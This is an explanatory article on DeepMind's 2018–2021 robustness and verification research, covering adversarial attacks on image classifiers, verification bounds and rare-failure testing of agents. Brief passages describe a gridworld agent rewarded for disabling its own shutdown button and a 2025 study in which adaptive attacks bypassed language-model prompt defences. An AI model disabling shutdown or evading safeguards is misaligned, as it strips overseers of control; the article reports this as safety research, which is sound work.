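# DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI Research Programme, 2018 to 2021

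## What was the programme, and what did it set out to do?

Robust and Verified AI was a research programme at DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A group under the computer scientist Pushmeet Kohli ran it from 2018 to 2021. The group wanted neural networks to behave correctly on every input in a stated range, whereas the usual aim is good average performance. It also wanted to prove this where it could. It published search methods that find rare failures, training methods that make them rarer, and algorithms that prove certain failures impossible. Most of the experiments used image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed number of categories. The results are now of historical interest, since large language models have taken over most of the field.

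### Average accuracy and rare errors

Developers usually judge a trained network by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples that the network never saw in training. If the inputs a system receives in use come independently from the same distribution as the test examples, test accuracy is a fair estimate of how often the system will be right. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) argued that test accuracy is not enough where safety is critical. An attacker will not pick inputs at random, and some errors are too rare for a test set to reveal. A failure that affects one input in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, but a system that makes millions of decisions will encounter it.

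The group published its own illustration on DeepMind's website in March 2019, in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019). A network correctly classified a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After the group added a carefully calculated pattern of noise that changed no pixel by more than 0.0078, the network classified the image as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0078 is two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for a person to notice.

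An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. In the sloth example, ε is 0.0078.

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss, the measure of the network's error that training minimises. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the radius. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeats. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, ran 200 such steps from each of 10 random starting points for every test image. Adversarial training runs attacks of this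 kind during training, so that the network learns from the attacked images. It often produces networks that resist attack, but it does not prove that they are robust.

The literature is hard to follow unless the reader distinguishes three accuracy figures. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 unaltered test images right. An attack then makes it misclassify 30 of those 90, and a separate algorithm proves, for 45 images, that no change within the radius alters the classifier's correct answer.

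- Clean accuracy is 90%, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is 60%, the share still correct under this particular attack. It is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack might break more.
- Verified accuracy is 45%, the share for which a proof exists. It is a lower limit, because a better proof method might cover more. Verified error is 100% minus this, so 55%.

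True robustness lies somewhere between 45% and 60%. For the 15 images in between, nobody knows whether the attack was too weak or the proof method too crude. Gowal and colleagues gave an example of an attack that was too weak. PGD failed to make the model misclassify a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the model classify it as a two.

### What a specification is

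The proof side of the programme had a precursor in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version July 2016) used "Verified AI" for the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. A conventional verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. It checks whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, typically returns a counterexample.

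Seshia and colleagues listed five obstacles to doing this with AI, one of which was writing down the property a system should satisfy. A car's vision module may have to tell humans from other objects, for example, but nobody can write a formula that defines what a human looks like, pixel by pixel. They suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the learned component, for instance that it must always keep a minimum distance from any object.

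DeepMind's group mostly stayed with the network itself and chose properties that need no definition of a human or a sloth. Take an image whose correct label a person has already supplied, and require that the label stay the same for every image close to it. This is a specification in the sense the group used: a stated relation between a system's inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a given set. In the form that Gowal and colleagues gave it,

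cᵀz + d ≤ 0 for every input in the set.

Here z is the network's output, a list of one score per category, and the network picks the category with the highest score. The vector c and the number d specify how the scores must relate. If the requirement is that the network must not mistake a sloth for a race car, c is 1 in the race-car position, −1 in the sloth position and 0 everywhere else, and d is 0. The formula then means that the race-car score is never higher than the sloth score for any image in the set, which contains all images within ε of the photograph. Each inequality covers one wrong category, so a classifier for the ten handwritten digits needs nine per image.

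The same form covers other properties. Dvijotham and colleagues gave the examples of a network whose output must never fall when one of its inputs rises, and of an attacker who may alter only a limited number of pixels.

Checking a specification then becomes an optimisation problem: finding the input in the set that gives the largest value of cᵀz + d, the worst case. If that maximum is no greater than zero, the specification holds for every input in the set. An attack like PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum, since it tests actual inputs, whereas a proof requires an upper bound, a number that the maximum cannot exceed.

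In formal methods, a verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it also certifies every true property given enough time. Soundness is indispensable, since an unsound proof of safety gives no more assurance than a test. The group was willing to compromise on completeness because exact answers take so much computation.

### Why exact verification is hard

Most of these networks alternate between two operations. One forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The other applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each sum, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a linear function, and standard methods would find its maximum quickly. But each ReLU can either pass its input through or output zero, so analysing a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ separate cases. Katz, Barrett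 and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that this exponential growth also occurs in practice when a solver simply goes through the cases.

Even a cleverer algorithm almost certainly couldn't avoid this for all networks, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns one of those problems, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their opposites. The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes at least one entry in every clause true.

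The translation turns each variable into an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The opposite of x is 1 − x. A clause with entries a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The network outputs the sum of these clause values. With m clauses, the sum reaches m only if all of them hold, so deciding whether some input brings the output to m solves the puzzle.

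The proof must also deal with fractional inputs, which a network accepts and 3SAT does not. Katz and colleagues tried to force the inputs towards 0 or 1 with a small tolerance. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this allows solutions that correspond to no true-or-false assignment. They repaired the proof, and the original conclusion stood. (An exact test is possible, because ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.) Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Replacing the ReLU does not, in general, remove the hardness either. Dvijotham and colleagues gave a short hardness proof for one-layer networks that use the smooth, S-shaped sigmoid function instead.

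Sälzer and Lange's argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs whose state is open, and much less from the size of the input. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. *Reluplex* avoided most of the forks on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and proved, among other things, that they never indicate a clear path when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Those networks had 300 ReLUs each, whereas the largest network that Gowal and colleagues used on small images the following year had 230,000 hidden units.

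The group used relaxation, which replaces the hard optimisation problem with an easier one whose answer is guaranteed to bound the answer to the hard one. Kohli explained the idea in a podcast interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He said that a room contains infinitely many points, but six planes (the walls, floor and ceiling) enclose them all. Similarly, a verifier can enclose all the permitted inputs in a simple shape, pass that shape through the network layer by layer, and check where it ends up. Software analysts had long used this method, called abstract interpretation, on ordinary programs.

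The shape that bounds the network's outputs also encloses outputs the network can never produce. If nothing in the shape violates the specification, the specification holds. If something does, the verifier cannot determine whether the network could actually produce that output. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Kohli thought the history of software gave grounds for optimism. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet engineers now have good tools that can decide this for many of the programs they write.

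### The plan of March 2019

The closest thing the programme has to a manifesto is a blog post published on 28 March 2019, which also appeared on DeepMind's safety blog as *Towards Robust and Verified AI*. Kohli and colleagues borrowed the term "bug" from programming and defined it as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. By this definition, a network that scores 99% on its test set can still have many bugs. Software engineers have tools for finding bugs, from small automated tests to formal verification, but most of these tools don't work on networks with hundreds of millions of parameters and little visible structure. Kohli and colleagues therefore set out three lines of work.

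The first task was testing, in which a search procedure should look for the situations where the system does worst instead of sampling situations at random. In their post, Kohli and colleagues extended this from image classifiers to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They included natural failures as well as deliberate attacks, since an agent may meet a maze that it cannot handle. Such a search can show that a bug exists, but when it finds nothing, the system may be sound or the search may have been poor. Kohli and colleagues warned that weak attacks give a false sense of security.

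The second line of research was training networks to be consistent with a specification from the start. Adversarial training is one way to do this, but the post focused on certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound must be quick to compute and change smoothly enough with the network's parameters for training to reduce it. The group's main candidate was interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits for each value in each layer.

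The third part was formal verification. Its aim was to use the mathematical theory of duality to compute tighter bounds on the worst violation of a property, for a wider range of networks and properties than earlier verifiers could handle.

The post closed with four directions for the future:

- using machine learning to build the attacks and verifiers themselves, since hand-made ones would struggle to keep up with larger systems;
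- public tools for engineers, with some standardisation of the tests;
- specifications that matter directly in the real world, beyond small changes to images;
- learning specifications from partial human statements and from feedback, because correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

In the third and fourth items, the group acknowledged significant limits in the field. Most results concerned small changes to pixels, which were convenient to formalise and which the group described as a testbed. Nobody had a general method for writing down what people want from a complicated system.

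### The group and its papers

The post's notes list the members of the "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group" as Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. They also list fourteen collaborators from elsewhere in DeepMind, including Rudy Bunel, Avraham Ruderman and Csaba Szepesvari. Kohli had come about two years earlier from Microsoft Research, where he had worked on formal methods as a student. By 2019 he was also running DeepMind's science programme, which included its work on protein structure. The group's name varied, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of a 2021 talk, calls it the "Robust and Verified AI team".

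The main papers, by year of first publication:

- 2018: *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*; *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*; *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*; *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation*; *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-case Analysis*; *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.
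- 2019: *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*; *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*; *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*; *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.
- 2020: *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*; *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming*.
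- 2021: *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*; *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*; *Make Sure You're Unsure*.

### Robustness as safety research

DeepMind presented this work as part of AI safety. In September 2018 the company opened a safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* on the forum LessWrong. The first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical safety into specification (getting the system's purpose right), robustness (withstanding disturbances) and assurance (being able to monitor and control the system once it runs). Kohli's group worked mainly on robustness, although testing and proof arguably belong under assurance. The group's papers also use "specification" differently from the blog, to mean a formula that somebody has already chosen rather than the problem of choosing the right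 objective.

In the interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers with social impact, Kohli argued that robustness is safety work and that reliability helps make ambitious uses of AI possible. He said many people instead treat safety as a burden on top of developers' real work. He compared safety to a seatbelt, which hardly changes the odds of arriving on a one-kilometre drive but makes a driver much likelier to complete a drive around the world. He also agreed with Wiblin's comparison to bridges, which nobody builds first and then hands to a separate team to stop them falling down. Kohli expected any known defect to cause harm eventually, because either an attacker will exploit it or natural conditions will trigger it.

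The argument is persuasive for failures that hurt the developer. It is weaker when a product works well enough to sell and the remaining risk falls on other people, and it leaves timing open. Wiblin asked whether it might be better to hold back some work on capabilities until reliability had caught up. Kohli replied that this depends on context, and that safety-critical uses require an understanding of the system that an experiment does not. He was more definite about the limits of proof, saying "you can only verify what you can specify." When asked whether formal verification would work for the systems people want to use, he said that the technical problem was very hard but approachable, and that deciding what to verify was more critical.

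That limit was also the clearest difference between his group and DeepMind's technical safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could in principle take on any intellectual task. Kohli described the two as sister teams that worked closely together and shared techniques. His team worked on problems that already existed, while the AGI team worked on those that more powerful systems would bring. He thought the underlying issues were much the same, except that a system for a narrow domain needs only a narrow language to specify what it should do, and nobody knew what language would work for an agent that can do anything.

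The long-term team's publications start from this gap. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small game boards on which an agent sees one score, the reward, while a second, hidden score records what the designers want. They called it a robustness problem when the agent does badly even though the two scores agree, and a specification problem when the scores differ. On one board, the agent must cross a tile that shuts it down half the time, but it can step on a button that disables the shutdown. The reward favours pressing the button, although the designers want the agent to leave it alone, so proving that the agent maximises its reward would not help. Leike and colleagues left formal verification out of the suite because they found it hard to turn into a board game, not because they thought it unimportant.

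*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and others at DeepMind, went further and proposed doing without a formal statement of the user's wishes. It assumed that a system could learn those wishes from data accurately enough. Kohli's group instead started with a precise formula, usually a modest one, and sought certainty that the network satisfies it. The two approaches are closest in the last of the four directions in the March 2019 post, learning specifications from human feedback. Leike is among those thanked in the post for their contributions.

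## Why can a network pass an attack and still not be robust?

Kohli's group warned in March 2019 that weak attacks give a false sense of security, and it already had its own evidence for this. A year earlier, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had re-tested five published defences for image classifiers. Four gave almost no protection against attacks suited to the defence.

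### Adversarial risk and its substitute

Nobody can measure a network's loss on its worst possible input, since that would mean searching every possible image and knowing the correct label for each one, which is what the network is supposed to learn. Uesato and colleagues therefore used a local version, which they called adversarial risk:

L = E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

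Here m is the network, x is an image, y is its correct label, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over images. The loss counted for each image is the largest that any allowed change can cause. If ε is small enough that the changed image x′ still shows the same thing, y is still the correct label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is 100% minus true robust accuracy.

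For a large network the maximum is out of reach, so researchers run an attack f, which produces one altered image f(x) for each original, and report

L̂ = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ].

Since f(x) is one of the images the maximum covers, L̂ can never exceed L. The error measured on an ordinary test set may be too high or too low by chance, and a larger test set reduces the discrepancy. But any error in L̂ makes the network look more robust than it is, and adding test images does not remove it.

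Uesato and colleagues called the difference, L − L̂, the network's obscurity to the attack. If an attack leaves a classifier with 60% accuracy and its true robust accuracy is 50%, its obscurity to that attack is 10 percentage points. Nobody can calculate obscurity exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. A developer who trains or selects a network for a low L̂ may get one with fewer failures, or only one whose failures the attack can't find.

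Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave a simple example of the second outcome. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking of the categories, so every adversarial example still works. But it pushes the network's confidence in its top category so close to 100% that the slope of the usual training loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. They found a published classifier with almost all its slopes at zero, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

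### An attack that needs only loss values

PGD needs the gradient, the list of slopes that describe how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, which rounds values. For these, Uesato and colleagues adapted simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method that James Spall published in 1992. They took the score of the correct category minus the highest other score, which is negative when the network is wrong, and tried to push it down:

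1. Start at a random point within the allowed radius of the original image.
2. Draw a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value.
3. Run the network on two images, one with δv added and one with δv subtracted, where δ is a small number (0.01 in the experiments).
4. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2δ to get the slope along v, then multiply by v to get a rough slope for each pixel.
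5. Average these estimates over many random patterns.
6. Move the image in the direction that lowers the loss, pull it back within the radius, and return to step 2.

The method measures one number for each random pattern, and averaging the resulting estimates approximates the slope for every pixel. Suppose a loss has only two inputs, with true slopes of 3 and −1. The pattern (+1, +1) gives a slope of 2, and multiplying that by the pattern gives the estimate (2, 2). The pattern (+1, −1) gives a slope of 4 and the estimate (4, −4). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, −1), which is exactly right. With many pixels, it takes many random patterns for the errors to cancel out. The method also measures changes over a finite distance, so it can detect a drop in the loss that the slope at a single point does not reveal.

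The main experiments used 8,192 samples per step and at most 100 steps. That takes a lot of computation, but a smaller run can make a network seem more robust than it is. On an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SPSA with 256 samples per step reduced accuracy to 29%, while 8,192 samples reduced it to zero.

### What was left of the defences

Uesato and colleagues first reproduced each defence's result against the kind of attack its inventors had used, then attacked the defence again. Besides ImageNet, they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories.

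| Defence | Data and ε | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy left | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend: a generative model moves the image towards typical training images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | below 1% | Gradient steps over many random settings |
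| High-level guided denoiser: a second network cleans the image | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on both networks together |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | below 47% | PGD, with SPSA as a check |

The figures in the third column differ slightly from those in the original papers because Uesato and colleagues standardised the conditions. They used 1,000 images per defence, except for PixelDefend, which was slow to attack. For PixelDefend they used 100 images and implemented the clean-up step differently, so that result is approximate.

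Only two of the defences required the gradient-free attack. The denoiser had won a competition at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. Its inventors tested it on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, which may fail only because the defence has changed which images fool the classifier. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so Uesato and colleagues treated denoiser and classifier as one network and ran plain PGD on it.

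Another test used a detector that flagged images to which a generative model assigned low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples and wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. It caught none when the attack's objective was changed to favour high-probability images as well as misclassification.

Adversarial training was the exception. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, so SPSA was the weaker attack. On only 0.2% of images did SPSA succeed where PGD had failed. This is some evidence that adversarial training did more than obscure the network's gradients, though Uesato and colleagues called it far from conclusive.

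A separate group reached much the same view at the same time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on missing, random or numerically unusable gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards and substituted a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, rather than estimating slopes from loss values. JPEG compression produces output that closely resembles its input, so they calculated the gradient as if that step did nothing. Both groups tested PixelDefend and random resizing, and reduced the accuracy of each to below 10%.

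One of their cases shows how training itself can produce obscurity. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, which ordinary PGD cannot handle. Its inventors built a special attack for it, trained the network against that attack and reported 80% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Adversarial images made for a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because the special attack had full access to the network and should have reduced accuracy at least as much if it was working properly.

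### Failures that PGD misses anyway

Gowal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1. PGD failed to change the classification with 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two. PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point, so it can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. Additional starting points help only if one of them leads to a misclassified image.

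Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, traced some of these failures to the quantity that PGD tries to increase. A common choice is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. This steers PGD towards whichever wrong category currently scores highest, even if that category can never outscore the correct one within the radius.

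Their illustration has one input and three categories. Moving the input to the right raises category 1's score, but never enough to change the classification, while moving it to the left gives category 2 the highest score. An attack that starts on the right moves further right and fails, so an attack with two random starts succeeds only 75% of the time. The alternative, MultiTargeted, makes a separate run for each wrong category and increases only that category's score relative to the correct one. In this example, it always succeeds with two runs.

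They proved more generally that one run per wrong category always finds the worst case if the network is linear throughout the allowed region and the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). This is because a linear function on such a region has no local peaks lower than its maximum, and the largest violation must be the maximum of one of the score differences. In a simulation with random linear classifiers and three categories, the ordinary attack found 96.16% of the possible failures, but only 92.39% when a single wrong category was reachable. Good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong categories, so the ordinary attack misses a larger share of their failures.

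Real networks are only approximately linear, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for them. The gains on public CIFAR-10 models were modest but consistent. The last column below combines MultiTargeted with the ordinary loss.

| Model | ε | Accuracy on public leaderboard | Best earlier attack | Tuned ordinary PGD | With MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's model, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.42% | 88.21% | 88.36% |
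| Madry's model, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.21% | 44.51% | 44.51% | 44.03% |
| TRADES model, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 56.53% | 53.44% | 53.70% | 53.07% |

On the digits, carefully tuned plain PGD did slightly better. Gowal and colleagues explained that this network is far from linear around its test images, so extra starting points matter more than the choice of loss. On ImageNet, a network with special denoising layers looked more robust than the standard version under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under the new attack, MultiTargeted. A weak attack can therefore mislead researchers about which design is more robust, as well as about how robust each one is.

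### From advice to standard tests

In February 2019, researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen turned these experiences into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). They asked anyone proposing a defence to try hard to break it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of that defence. Their checklist included simple consistency tests. A larger ε should never make an attack less successful, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference if the attack has converged. Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA, which they recommended for this test, should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones when compared image by image. They also warned that completely ineffective defences could pass every item on the list.

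Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines got their evaluations wrong, and in 2020 they proposed AutoAttack as an automatic minimum test. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth works without gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two. For 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

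*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with fixed radii and independent re-testing. It excluded classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at run time, because no standard attack evaluates these reliably. These exclusions would cover JPEG compression, random resizing and PixelDefend. The leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks. The top three CIFAR-10 entries in October 2021, all from DeepMind, had also been tested with MultiTargeted, which lowered their AutoAttack scores by at most 0.06 percentage points. Close agreement between strong attacks is reassuring, but the scores are still upper limits on the networks' true robust accuracy.

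*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticized the standard, arguing that AutoAttack's changes at ε = 8/255 are so conspicuous that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. The objection holds to some extent against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but AutoAttack doesn't try to evade one, and the 2018 result with the generative model suggests how quickly such detection can fail. A more practical weakness is that any fixed choice of loss misses some adversarial examples. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable, and that switching between two in one run lowered measured accuracy by about one more percentage point on average.

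The same lesson applies to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass a dozen recent defences against malicious prompts. Most of these defences had stopped almost every attack in their original evaluations.

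## How can an agent's rare catastrophic failures be found?

An attack on an image classifier can follow the slope of the loss towards a mistake, but a test of a reinforcement-learning agent often shows only whether the agent crashed during a run of hundreds of steps. If it crashes once in 100,000 tries, nearly every test gives the same result, and there is no slope to follow. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, to learn which situations are dangerous, then tested the finished agent mostly in those.

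### The cost of random testing

Developers usually evaluate an agent by running it from many randomly drawn starting situations and averaging the results. Each run is an episode. One type of agent in the study controlled a simulated human body and had to keep it standing. Of the five agents of this type, the median one fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after a training run of slightly under 300,000. If a tester spent 300,000 more episodes on random tests, the chance of seeing no fall at all would be

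(1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ 6.5%.

A test longer than the agent's whole training would still find no failures about one time in fifteen. Most testers run far fewer episodes in evaluation than in training, and a test of 10,000 episodes has about a 91% chance of finding no failures.

To show that an agent fails less than once in N runs, testers generally need at least N runs. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of a carmaker that considers one at-fault accident worse than the loss of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not release a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles, and it must drive at least that far to check. Even 100 million miles without a crash is weak evidence, because a car that averages one crash over that distance would complete it without crashing 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the company needs about 300 million miles without a crash.

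Random testing works well for classifiers because no single mistake counts for much. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that

n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

random tests are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the true average loss is no more than ε above the measured one. (Here ε is the permitted error in the estimate, not a perturbation radius.) The number a is the largest possible loss. For a classifier that loses one point per mistake, a is 1, and about 15,000 test images guarantee an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence. If a crash counts 100 million times as much as an ordinary mile, a² is 10¹⁶, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

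In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues slightly overstated the problem by putting the chance of missing every failure in 2/p episodes, where p is the failure rate, at more than 50%. Their own formula gives e⁻², or about 14%.

### Finding one failure, or measuring how many there are

A tester can choose the situation in which an episode starts, such as the shape of a race track. Call this the start, x. The outcome also depends on chance events that the tester can neither see nor control, including any randomness in the agent's actions, so the agent may fail from a given start on one occasion and succeed on the next. The failure probability is therefore a function of the start:

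f*(x) = the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x.

A failure probability predictor is a learned function f that approximates f*. The agent's overall failure probability, p, is the average of f* over the starts that occur naturally. Uesato and colleagues assumed that running the agent takes substantial resources, since a real test may need a physical car and a human driver, but that drawing a start and computing f takes almost none. A tester can therefore use f to screen huge numbers of starts and run the agent from only a few.

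The predictor has two uses. In failure search, the tester wants to find one failure as soon as possible, perhaps to debug the agent or to train it on that case. In risk estimation, the tester wants to know p, the probability that the agent fails.

If f* were known exactly, the fastest search would run the agent repeatedly from the start with the highest f*. With a learned f this is risky. The highest point may be hard to locate, and f may be high there only because the predictor is wrong. Uesato and colleagues used a more cautious procedure:

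1. Draw n starts at random from the natural distribution. They used 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Compute f for each, and run the agent from the start with the highest value.
3. If the agent does not fail, draw n new starts and repeat.

A large n makes the search rely heavily on the predictor. If the predictor is poor, a small n helps by spreading the tests over more varied starts.

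### Importance sampling and the square root

Risk estimation needs a correction, because an agent tested mostly in dangerous situations will fail far more often than it would in normal use. Importance sampling supplies it. The tester draws starts from a distribution q instead of the natural distribution p_X, and counts each failure with the weight

w(x) = p_X(x) / q(x).

If q produces some start ten times as often as it occurs naturally, each failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. The average weighted count over all runs is then an unbiased estimate of p, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. This is true for any q that has some chance of producing each start from which the agent can fail.

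The choice of q does affect the variance, which is how widely the estimates scatter around p. Write c for the outcome of a run, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of wc is p whatever q is, so the variance is lowest when the average of (wc)² is lowest. Since c² = c, that average is

∫ p_X(x)² f*(x) / q(x) dx.

The tester has a fixed amount of sampling to distribute. At the best distribution, moving a little sampling from one start to another cannot lower the total, so the marginal benefit, p_X² f*/q², must be the same everywhere. It follows that

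q(x) is proportional to p_X(x) √f*(x).

Uesato and colleagues proved the same result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The square root is there because outcomes are random. If the start alone determined whether the agent fails, f* would be 0 or 1 everywhere, the square root would change nothing, and the best method would sample only from starts that lead to failure.

Suppose 99% of starts are easy, with a failure probability of 0.00001, and the other 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.01.

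| | Easy starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Natural share × √f* | 0.00313 | 0.00100 |
| Share of runs under optimal sampling | 76% | 24% |
| Weight of each failure | 1.31 | 0.041 |

The overall failure probability is about 0.00011, so random testing produces one failure in about 9,100 runs. Optimal sampling produces one in about 410. It also cuts the variance per run from 0.00011 to 0.000017, so the tester needs about 6.4 times fewer runs for the same precision.

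Concentrating harder on the dangerous starts can find failures faster but measure risk less accurately. Sampling in proportion to f* itself would devote 91% of the runs to hard starts and produce a failure about every 110 runs. But the occasional failure from an easy start would have a weight of 11, which would make the variance of the estimates exactly the same as under random testing. Running only hard starts would find failures faster still, at one per 100 runs, but it would never detect the 9% of the risk that comes from easy starts.

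Uesato and colleagues used rejection sampling to draw starts in the right proportions. They drew a start from the natural distribution, kept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discarded it and drew again. The discarded starts take almost no compute because the agent never runs from them. Calculating the weights also requires the average of √f over the natural distribution, which the tester can calculate from a very large number of draws, again without running the agent.

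The square root is optimal only if the predictor f equals the true failure probability f*. Uesato and colleagues therefore let the tester change the exponent from ½ to another value α. A larger α may work better if the predictor overestimates failure probabilities, and a smaller one if it underestimates them.

### Learning from weaker agents

A predictor would normally learn from runs of the agent under test. But an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes would provide only two or three failures in 300,000, too few to show what dangerous starts have in common. Classical methods for rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, work best with a continuous score of how close each run came to failure, but here the only information was whether the run failed.

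Uesato and colleagues used records from training instead. An agent fails much more often early in training than at the end, and those early episodes had already been run during training. Each record contained an episode's start, its outcome and a description of the agent at that time. The description included how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions to make it explore. The predictor learned to estimate the probability of failure from the start and the description. Uesato and colleagues called this a continuation approach.

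They explained why it can work with an idealised case in which the failure probability is a product,

f*(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

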